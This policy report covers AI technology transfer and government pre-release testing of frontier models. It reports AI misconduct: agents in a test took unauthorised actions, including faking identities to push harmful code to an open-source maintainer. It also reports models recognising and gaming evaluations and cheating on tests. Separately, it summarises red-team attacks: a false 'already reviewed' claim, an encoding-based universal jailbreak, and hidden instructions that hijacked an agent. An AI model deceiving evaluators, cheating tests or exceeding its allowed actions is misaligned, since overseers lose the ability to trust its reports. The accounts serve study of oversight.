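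Foreign companies had a reason to share more technology than their home countries would have liked. Choi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Dynamics of Technology Transfer*, find that American companies weighed the risk that a Chinese venture posed to their own profits but ignored the harm to other American firms. Similarly, an AI developer in third or fourth place might sell know-how that the leaders would never sell, because the leaders would lose much of the resulting business. That would help a partner that can bargain with several developers, and it would give Washington a reason to intervene even when the developer is willing to sell.

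### How the know-how moved

Chinese carmakers got little of it through formal sales of technology. Bai and colleagues found 10,626 patent transfers and licences involving the car industry, of which only 27 came from joint ventures.

Workers who changed employers were more important. The economists used LinkedIn profiles to trace 617 people who had moved from joint ventures to Chinese carmakers. Of these, 27% went to their venture's own Chinese partner, about three times the share expected if they had chosen at random. These moves account for roughly 34% of the know-how that passed to partners. Shared suppliers account for another 14%. A parts maker that had learned to meet a German company's standards could sell the same quality to a Chinese one. A venture's car model and its partner's had twelve suppliers in common on average, compared with about five for an unconnected pair.

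Both percentages are rough because LinkedIn covers only some workers, the supplier records are incomplete, and firms that already resemble each other may simply hire the same people. The two channels leave about half of the effect unexplained. Some of the rest probably came from the partner watching the venture at work, since the effect grew with the number of cars the venture had made and did not depend on how many the partner had made itself. The effect was strongest when both factories were in the same province but still substantial when they were not.

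### South Korea learns to design reactors

South Korea gained more technology from one nuclear reactor contract than most of China's carmakers gained from their joint ventures. In the 1980s it had several foreign-built reactors and wanted to design its own. American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors, so manufacturers were short of work. Combustion Engineering, a smaller American competitor of Westinghouse, won the order for two reactors at Yonggwang in 1987 by offering to teach the Koreans how to design them.

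The contracts made Korean companies responsible for the project, with Combustion Engineering as their subcontractor. Korean engineers worked on the design with the subcontractor's staff at its offices in Connecticut. Combustion Engineering also handed over documents and the computer programs used to calculate how a reactor will behave. The Koreans then applied what they had learned to a series of similar reactors at home, gaining more practice with each one. They later developed a larger design, the APR1400, which they sold to the UAE.

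All of this addressed the problem that a buyer cannot judge know-how before seeing it. South Korea was buying two power stations anyway, and it could judge the teaching by whether the reactors worked. It could also offer many future orders, and it had engineers and manufacturers who could use what they learned.

Know-how did not make South Korea fully independent. For years it still depended on foreign companies for the main coolant pumps, the control system and some of the design software. Westinghouse had acquired Combustion Engineering's reactor business in 2000, and in October 2022 it sued the Korean state companies KEPCO and KHNP in Washington, arguing that the APR1400 contained its technology and that the companies needed American permission to export it. A judge dismissed the case in 2023 because only the US government can enforce those export rules, but the dispute still threatened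 Korean sales.

The companies settled in January 2025, shortly before KHNP signed a contract to build two reactors in the Czech Republic. They kept the terms secret, but Korean newspapers later reported that for 50 years the Koreans would buy about $650 million of goods and services from Westinghouse for every reactor they exported and pay another $175 million in licence fees. If these figures are right, South Korea is still paying for know-how it began to acquire in 1987. As in China's joint ventures, the supplier worried far less about what its partner did at home than about competing with it abroad.

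### The UAE's promise on nuclear fuel

American law requires a formal agreement before the United States can export reactors or nuclear fuel to another country. The UAE needed one even for Korean reactors, because they contained American technology. The UAE and the United States signed their agreement in May 2009, and it took effect that December. Ten days later, a group led by KEPCO won the contract, worth about $20 billion, for four reactors at Barakah.

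The agreement bars the UAE from enriching uranium or reprocessing used fuel on its territory. Enrichment can produce fuel for a power station or, if continued long enough, material for a bomb. Reprocessing separates plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb. The UAE also had to accept wider inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). If the UAE broke these terms, the United States could stop cooperating and demand the return of what it had supplied.

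These commitments are binding and unusually strict, but the UAE gave up little by accepting them. It had already announced in 2008 that it would forgo enrichment, and making fuel for only four reactors would have been expensive. It could buy enriched uranium from several countries, and in 2012 it signed contracts with six suppliers to cover the first fifteen years. In return, the UAE can ask to renegotiate its terms if the United States gives another country in the Middle East better ones. This clause had practical value because Saudi Arabia resisted a similar ban for years.

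The comparison with AI is weakest on fuel. Enriched uranium is much the same from any supplier, and a country can store enough to run its reactors for years. But a country that gives up training its own frontier models cannot stockpile future ones, and the few companies that could replace its supplier may be subject to the same government as that supplier.

The UAE learned to run nuclear reactors but not to design them. KEPCO is a minority owner of the company that operates the reactors, which now supply about a quarter of the country's electricity. Stargate UAE has a similar split.

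### Which channels does AI leave open?

A data centre that runs a developer's encrypted model is much like a knockdown-kit factory. In both, the local company provides the building, the power and the staff, and the most valuable component arrives finished. The local company can learn even less from a purely online service, because none of the supplier's work takes place in the country.

| Channel | Joint ventures in China's car industry | AI service over a network | AI in a local data centre |
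|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who change jobs | The largest channel that economists measured | Sales and support staff, who rarely know how to train a model | Engineers who can run a large cluster |
| Shared suppliers | Parts makers that served both firms | Almost none | Chip makers, builders and power companies |
| Watching the partner work | Daily contact in a shared company | None | The site, but not the model if the developer seals off its machines |
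| Studying the product | Buying a car and taking it apart | The model's answers | The model's answers, unless the host can read the weights |

The movement of workers matters most, and it depends on where the work is done. A Chinese engineer at a joint venture could see how a foreign company designed and tested its cars, then take a job at a local company. The people who know how a frontier model's training went wrong and how the team fixed it mostly work at the developer's own offices. A partner could try to bring some of that work home by asking for a research laboratory that trains models, much as China did with carmakers in 1994. A sales office would not pass on this knowledge, even if it were called an AI hub.

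Alternatively, the partner could send its people to the developer for training, as South Korea did. Frontier developers have much less reason to agree than Combustion Engineering had. Combustion Engineering was short of orders, and the South Koreans it trained would need many years to become competitors. A few engineers who understood a leading AI developer's methods could be useful to a rival within months. The training could also count as an export of technical information, which the US government would have to approve.

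Suppliers are a more promising route to technology transfer. Cerebras, the chip company that worked with G42 on Jais, had no reason to fear a customer that could train models.

AI also offers a route for technology transfer that the car industry lacked. A customer can ask a model many thousands of questions and use the answers to train another model, a method called distillation. This can transfer much of the original model's ability without revealing how the developer produced it. But the leading developers' terms of service forbid customers to build competing models this way, and a developer can close the accounts of those it catches. Distillation also doesn't teach customers how to train a frontier model, since it requires a better model to learn from.

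Open-weight models and published research, which helped Abu Dhabi produce K2 Think, are a safer source of know-how and do not require a partnership. A country may therefore learn more by paying its engineers to work on open models than by securing a technology-transfer clause in a memorandum.

### What would inspectors measure?

Nuclear inspectors can detect missing material by measuring what remains. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for one bomb, and it designs its inspections to detect the loss of that much. This method would not reveal the theft of an AI model's weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte and fits on a pocket-sized drive.

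Enrichment also needs specialised plants, which makes a ban on it fairly easy to define. The nearest equivalent in AI is a very large training run, which needs thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors could count the chips and read the power meters, but they would also have to know what the chips were doing, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. Much of today's training consists of having a model attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts, so training now includes a lot of inference, which is also the work chips do when serving customers. Inspectors would probably need trustworthy records of individual computing jobs, like those that G42's monitoring system aims to provide.

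A cryptographic fingerprint can help check that a data centre runs an approved model by confirming that the weights are the ones testers examined. It does not cover the filters around the model or the developer's instructions to it, both of which the developer can change in an afternoon.

Behaviour is even harder to inspect, because dangerous ability has no unit like the kilogram. An agreement that prohibited a model from helping to make a biological weapon would need a test, a passing score and a rule about how hard testers must try to get the model to help. If the testers found nothing, the model might be safe, or they might have asked the wrong questions.

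The nuclear agreement also puts most of the obligations on the buyer. IAEA inspectors check the UAE's plant at Barakah, but the UAE gained no right to inspect American nuclear sites. The conditions on chips at Stargate UAE likewise fall mostly on the buyer. A country that wants to test a frontier model before release is asking to put an obligation on the supplier, and the 2009 agreement offers no precedent for that.

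The UAE's own nuclear regulator is a better example. The operator of the first reactor at Barakah applied for a licence in 2015 and could not load fuel until the regulator granted one in February 2020, after reviewing the plant's safety and the operator's readiness. The regulator could insist on answers because the reactor was on Emirati soil and would earn nothing without a licence. A government can also refuse to let its ministries use an AI model until the developer explains its testing. But if the model runs abroad, the developer can refuse, lose that one customer and keep selling the model elsewhere.

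## Who tests the models, with what access, and to what effect?

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, both do *pre-deployment testing*, in which a body outside the developer examines a model's abilities and safeguards before release. Both need the developer's consent, and no safety institute can hold back a model as the Emirati regulator held back the reactor at Barakah. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that AISI neither approves nor bans models. AISI tells developers what it found.

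### Who decides what

Developers do most of the testing themselves, because they have the model first and can examine it while they train it. Government institutes bring knowledge that companies often lack, such as how a weapons specialist would judge an answer about a pathogen. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research do similar work but lack a government's authority and access to secret information. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists METR, AISI and CAISI among the outside organisations that have tested the company's models.

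Whoever tests a model, someone has to choose the tests, supply the model, see the results, and decide what to publish and whether to go ahead with the release. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer supplies the model and decides on the release. The developer and the government share the choice of tests more evenly. For example, when AISI looked for ways past OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in 2025, its experts devised the attacks, but OpenAI's policies defined misuse, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

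AISI also publishes some of its results. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI reported in May 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks. One was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take human experts about 20 hours. The newest version of the model finished it in six out of ten attempts, while a version AISI had tested earlier finished it in three. An institute that receives only an early version may underestimate what customers will get.

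### Levels of access

When a chatbot refuses to explain how to culture a dangerous virus, it may lack the knowledge, or its developer may have trained it to withhold the answer. A tester who can only send ordinary queries cannot tell which, so institutes ask for versions with some or all of the safeguards removed. One such version is a "helpful-only" model, which lacks the training that makes the public version refuse.

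| What the tester gets | What the tester can learn | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries to the public product | That some harmful requests succeed | Whether a refusal reflects ignorance or a safeguard |
| The finished product before release | The same, in time for the developer to act | The same |
| The product with account bans or single safeguards switched off | Which safeguards work without the others | How soon the full system would catch a real attacker |
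| A helpful-only model | What the model could do if its safeguards failed | How likely they are to fail |
| Safeguard designs, internal scores and written reasoning | Why an attack works and how to fix the cause | Whether an outsider could find the same attack |
| The weights, or tools for reading the model's internal activity | Whether the model recognises a test without writing so | What the internal signals mean |

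In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI most of the kinds of access in the middle of this table. It supplied helpful-only models and unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, switched off some protections during tests, and let AISI read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse. It also stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts. Anthropic gave both institutes versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with a record of known weaknesses, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Testers could also see live scores from its classifiers, separate models that screen conversations for harmful content. From these scores they could tell whether each change to an attack brought it closer to getting through.

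A real attacker gets none of this help. If AISI finds a *jailbreak*, or way round a model's safety rules, with the scores in view, the weakness exists but may be harder for a criminal to find than the test suggests. Testers with only the public product may instead understate the risk, because a determined group with a year to try might succeed where they failed after a week. Neither company's account includes letting the institutes hold the weights.

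### CAISI's five agreements

In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover research and testing before and after release. Testing can take place in classified environments, and staff from other agencies can take part, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers had often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

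OpenAI and Anthropic signed their agreements in August 2024. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The work now focuses mainly on national security, and it is partly meant to help the government compare American AI with other countries'.

That makes CAISI an awkward substitute for a foreign government's own tester. It might well catch a fault that would harm users in Canberra or Nairobi, but it answers to the US commerce secretary. The announcement does not commit CAISI to sharing results abroad, or guarantee it a minimum number of days, a minimum level of access or a right to publish. The figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret because one evaluation could be a two-day check or several months of attacks.

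### What the tests have changed

The best-documented cases come from accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published on the same day in September 2025. Both companies had reason to present the work as a success, but their accounts are specific about what went wrong.

AISI began attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The teams met about once a week. AISI would break a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would try again. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed reports, including some on faulty settings that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI repaired the settings, changed how it enforced its policies and retrained some classifiers. Towards the end, AISI could still find attacks that worked across the whole system, but these required sophisticated methods and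 set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before one succeeded.

The clearest case of government testers changing how a developer builds its defences comes from Anthropic. The testers found that they could get past an early classifier by falsely stating that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched that fault. The testers also built a universal jailbreak, one that works for many kinds of harmful request, by encoding conversations in a form that the classifiers missed. Anthropic then redesigned the safeguard to remove the whole class of weakness.

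CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its user. CAISI first thought attackers could not exploit them, then found a way by combining them with hidden instructions that hijack the agent. The attack worked about half the time. It let CAISI control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, so the flaws had probably already reached customers.

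AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. Some of that improvement must be the developers' own work. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested.

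There is much less evidence that testing affects release dates. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions a postponed launch in its account. A company can repair a filter in the last weeks of development at little expense, but it could lose customers by delaying a release, so developers have more reason to take advice about safeguards than advice to wait.

### A test that went wrong

In July 2026 AISI ran cybersecurity tests with the developers' safeguards off and internet access on. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. To get harmful code into a genuine open-source project, one agent made up identities and used them to try to persuade the maintainer. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. OpenAI's models also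 went beyond the scope of the exercise, and AISI told the company about it on 3 August, nine days after the evaluation began.

Anthropic accepted that failures in security controls and in the model's behaviour had both contributed. It paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened containment and monitoring. The tests that reveal most are also the hardest to contain, so developers now have a legitimate reason to limit what they give outsiders. This will be a bigger obstacle for a new institute than for AISI, which could point to two years of useful findings. A government that wants models without safeguards will have to show that it can keep them inside its test environment.

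### When the model suspects a test

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, AISI found that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). An alignment evaluation tests whether a model will do something its developer would not want when given the opportunity. If the model behaves well only because it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour with customers.

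Some invented figures show how much a tester could lose. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave in ordinary use. One test would expose such a model nine times out of ten if it suspected nothing, and a well-behaved model always passes. After a pass, the chance that the model is a bad one falls from 10% to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.011

If a bad model suspects it is being tested 96% of the time, and behaves well whenever it does, the test exposes it only 3.6% of the time (0.04 × 0.9). A pass then lowers the tester's estimate of the probability that the model is bad only from 10% to 9.7%.

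Repeating the test could help. If the model's suspicion varied at random, it would not suspect a test in about four runs out of a hundred, and a hundred runs without misbehavior would lower the estimate to about 0.3%. But suspicion probably depends on the scenario, and the few scenarios that seem real to the model may offer no interesting opportunity to misbehave. The example also assumes the worst about how the model responds to suspicion, but a model that wonders whether it is in a test may behave just as it would have anyway.

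A model's suspicion that it is being tested can even make its behaviour worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated AISI's July tests in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks nothing is real. A failed test is therefore still useful evidence when the model is suspicious, although a pass is less reassuring than it would otherwise be.

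Testers cannot catch every case in which a model recognises a test just by reading its written reasoning and discarding the runs that mention one. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that researchers who examined Mythos's internal activity found the model recognising tests and adjusting its behaviour without writing anything about it. It also reports that Apollo Research saw so much awareness of testing in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it expected to learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

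Anthropic has examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2. A judging model rated 43% of its audit transcripts as showing that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction. The 43% and AISI's 96% measure different things, since a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it.

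This kind of work requires access to the model's internals, which is the access developers have been least willing to give. As models get better at recognising tests, a partner that bargained for ordinary early access will learn less from it each year, while the developer's own researchers can still examine the internals.

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that AISI found cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that exploits a flaw in a test can appear to have solved a problem it could not solve otherwise. To catch this, testers need full records of each run, not just a score from the developer.

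### What institutes can share

Small countries could avoid some of these problems by relying on a stronger institute. The British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their releases in 2024. Each institute had its own agreements with the developers, so neither had to pass a confidential model to the other.

Joint testing by several institutes has been easier with models that anyone can download. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 together to compare their methods. A later exercise covered ten languages. Such exercises help new institutes learn to test and can expose weaknesses that an English-speaking team would miss, but they do not help those institutes get access to unreleased models.

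AISI's agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute is of this kind. AISI said on 25 May 2026 that the two had committed to work together on good evaluation practice and share research findings. Five weeks later, it issued a joint statement with Germany on developing AI safely. Through its agreement, Australia may learn from AISI how to run tests and what past tests have found. But a developer that gives AISI access to an unreleased model has not agreed to give Australia access, and AISI would risk its own access if it passed on confidential results.

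### Europe's power to demand access

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission a legal right to test AI models. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including with simulated attacks, and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and other information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

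The Commission can request access to a model through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model in the EU or withdraw it. AISI and CAISI have no comparable powers.

Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice that sets standards for the tests. Apollo Research (2026) explains that evaluations must be rigorous, minimise the risk of a model deliberately underperforming, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. Apollo specialises in testing for deception and so has a commercial interest in this emphasis, but AISI's results with Mythos 5.2 suggest the concern is justified.

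The Act does not require a developer to wait for the Commission to test a model before releasing it. It applies to models on the EU market, so it may not cover one that a developer offers only to American customers. A right to source code is also of little use without specialists who know what to look for.

Compulsion might also make developers less candid. Anthropic gave testers a list of known weaknesses to save them time searching, but a company that expected a fine might keep such a list to itself. The Commission can, however, offer to rely on voluntary tests for as long as they work, with its legal power as a fallback. That puts it in a stronger position than an institute that can only ask again.

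### Thirty days in Washington

The United States has kept its system voluntary. In June 2026, the White House directed federal agencies, through Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, to design a framework for early government access to the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers may then give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order rules out a compulsory licence.

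"Up to" makes the 30 days a maximum, so a developer could offer two days and still be within the framework. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards took about three months, so a 30-day window would have covered roughly a third of it.

Critics object to what the framework tests and who does the testing. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concludes that cybersecurity and national security take priority over wider safety concerns. A model that was poor at hacking but good at deceiving users might never qualify for review. The order also gives CAISI no role of its own, although CAISI has done dozens of evaluations, and the Commerce Department would not tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why.

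The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch its mistakes. There are also no public criteria for choosing the trusted partners who get early access. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. However, the extra step would take time, and there is little to spare in 30 days.

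Foreign governments have a further reason for concern, because a British or Emirati ministry can learn nothing from a classified threshold about the model it is buying, and the order does not provide for sharing the results with allies.

### Auditors whom the developers hire

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers of checks. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator that also checks them, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord creates no legal duty, though President Trump called it morally binding.

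The companies agreed on dates at a meeting with officials on 3 December. They are to hire the auditors by the end of the month and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House said the board committees "will aim" to meet by the end of January, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

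Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. A company can choose its own auditor, perhaps a lenient one. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets standards for those audits and requires listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion. Under the accord, the AI auditor's findings go to the company's board, with no requirement to share them with CAISI, foreign customers or the public.

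There are only about five frontier developers, so governments could assess their models themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on one developer's policy proposals, suggests that government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. It also argues that legal liability for severe harm would attach consequences to the other obligations. A company that might have to pay for a disaster would have more reason to want a strict auditor.

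### On whose terms?

| | Who chooses the tests | Who controls access | Who sees the results | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's voluntary testing | AISI, partly within the developer's policies | Developer | Developer and AISI, which publishes some | Developer |
| CAISI's agreements | Mainly CAISI | Developer | Developer and US agencies | Developer |
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Developer | US agencies, which may share them with developers | Developer |
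| EU AI Act | Commission, for its own evaluations | Commission can demand it | Commission and its experts | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |
| White House accord | Company and its auditor | Company | Company's board | Company |

AISI's work with OpenAI in 2025 was shared testing. The two teams met every week, and AISI's findings determined what OpenAI fixed next. But OpenAI supplied the versions AISI tested and could have ended the arrangement at any time. An institute's access can also change from one model to the next. Anthropic left AISI out of the pre-release testing of Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, the first time it had done so, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Only a week earlier, AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, and it later received Mythos 5.2 in time to test it before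 release.

Developers have kept inviting AISI back largely because it has experts in biological weapons and cyberattacks whom a company would struggle to hire, and because it reports flaws that the company wants to fix before criminals find them. This gives the institute some influence without any law. Its influence is weakest when it is likely to find that the model should not be released yet, because a developer may prefer not to receive that advice.

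## Can the developer's home government override the arrangement?

A safety institute that has earned a developer's trust can still lose access if the developer's home government objects. Britain and the European Union both had this problem in 2026 when they tried to examine Anthropic's Mythos models, which are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The US government intervened with a legal order in June and, according to press reports, with a request to developers in September.

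### Britain gets in and Brussels waits

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but withheld it from the public as too dangerous. It shared the model through Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations find and fix flaws in important software before attackers can use them. Twelve American technology companies formed the core group and about 40 other organisations also got access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. The model also went to AISI, and Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) describes AISI as the only recipient outside the United States.

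Farrell (2026) recounts in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos* that the institute published test results within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and that the British government wrote to business leaders about the danger two days later. Politico meanwhile asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe what they knew. Only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, and it had learned something about how Mythos worked but had not been able to test it.

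Much of Britain's advantage came from its staff. Farrell explains that AISI can pay technical experts twice the usual civil service salary and hire them quickly. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, employs its specialists on one-year contracts that can be renewed for up to six years in total. Applications for its lead scientific adviser opened in late 2024, and the post was still empty in April 2026.

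Early access also gave Britain something to offer other governments. Technology Secretary Liz Kendall told reporters in late April that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She wanted Britain to work on AI security with France, Germany and Canada. But AISI's standing rests on seeing models first, so if a developer stops sending them, the institute loses standing as well as test results.

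In May, OpenAI offered the European Commission its new GPT-5.5 Cyber. By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos without getting access, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, praised OpenAI for coming forward and said that a similar result with Anthropic would be ideal. He would not say whether the Commission had asked for Mythos. The Commission had not decided which of its bodies would use OpenAI's model or explained how it would keep such a model secure.

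OpenAI's offer could not replace access to Mythos, because tests of one company's model reveal little about another's, but it made Anthropic look less helpful. Within three weeks, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, although nobody involved has said that OpenAI's example was the reason.

The Commission confirmed Anthropic's offer of access on 1 June, after a meeting in San Francisco the week before. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that ENISA would get this access by joining Project Glasswing (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release*, 2026). Project members may use the model only for defence (Techzine, *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Anthropic Mythos*, 2026). This helps an agency find vulnerabilities in European networks, but a regulator would need wider permission to assess whether the model itself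 is safe.

The two sides were still negotiating the conditions when the US government acted. According to Info.sk, one sensitive condition was how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return.

### The order of 12 June

Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Anthropic released two versions of a newer model on 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale, with safeguards that block most help with hacking. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, went to vetted partners. AISI had tested both before the launch.

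Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. As Anthropic described it, the order had no exception for allied governments or their testers.

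Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, Americans included, because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals. An email address or credit card does not show a customer's citizenship, and a company account may have thousands of users. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The reasons for the order are much less certain than its effect. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable, but said that the letter gave no details. According to unnamed sources in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order*, researchers at Amazon had found the weakness, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took part in the company's contacts with the government before the order. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's case in public, writing that Anthropic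 had refused to fix the jailbreak and that the government wanted it fixed quickly and Fable back on sale.

Anthropic replied that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. The company accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts. Anthropic was losing customers quickly and had a strong reason to play down the flaw, while Sacks was defending an administration already in dispute with the company over military use of its models.

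Another, less well supported explanation is that officials feared a group linked to China had got into Mythos and might copy its abilities. This comes from a single-source report, and Anthropic said the government had never raised the issue. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, treats the uncertainty as a serious problem in itself, because outsiders can't tell what the government is trying to control when it decides privately and the facts are in dispute.

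Britain had tested the model early but had no say in the US order. In the House of Lords on 16 June, recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one peer asked whether ministers had sought Washington's assurance that it would lift the order once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. The minister said that Britain was in touch with the US government but that US export decisions were not for her to discuss. Another peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards before launch, including one that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed the tests but did not confirm the peer's account of the results. Both that account and Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak could be true, since a method can work for one kind of request and fail for the rest.

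The Commerce Department eased the order on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter and describes those who regained access as major American companies and government agencies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to propose a common scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic and the government had been unable to agree on whether the jailbreak in this case mattered.

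### Can export law reach a model on an American server?

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under a 2018 statute. An American laboratory may need a licence even to show a controlled design to a foreign engineer in its own building, because the regulations treat revealing controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, called a *deemed export*.

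This explains how the June order could apply to Anthropic's staff in San Francisco. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The law firm warned clients that the order could also cover indirect use. For example, a foreign employee could be using a controlled model without knowing it, because the company's sales software might send queries to Fable automatically.

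It is hard to say what Anthropic exports. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, the text goes to a data centre, where the model computes an answer that is sent back. If the data centre is in the United States, the weights stay in the country. Reddie observes that access to a capability crosses the border without possession of the technology. Hoefer lists three things that could count as the export: the weights, the act of inference and the capability itself.

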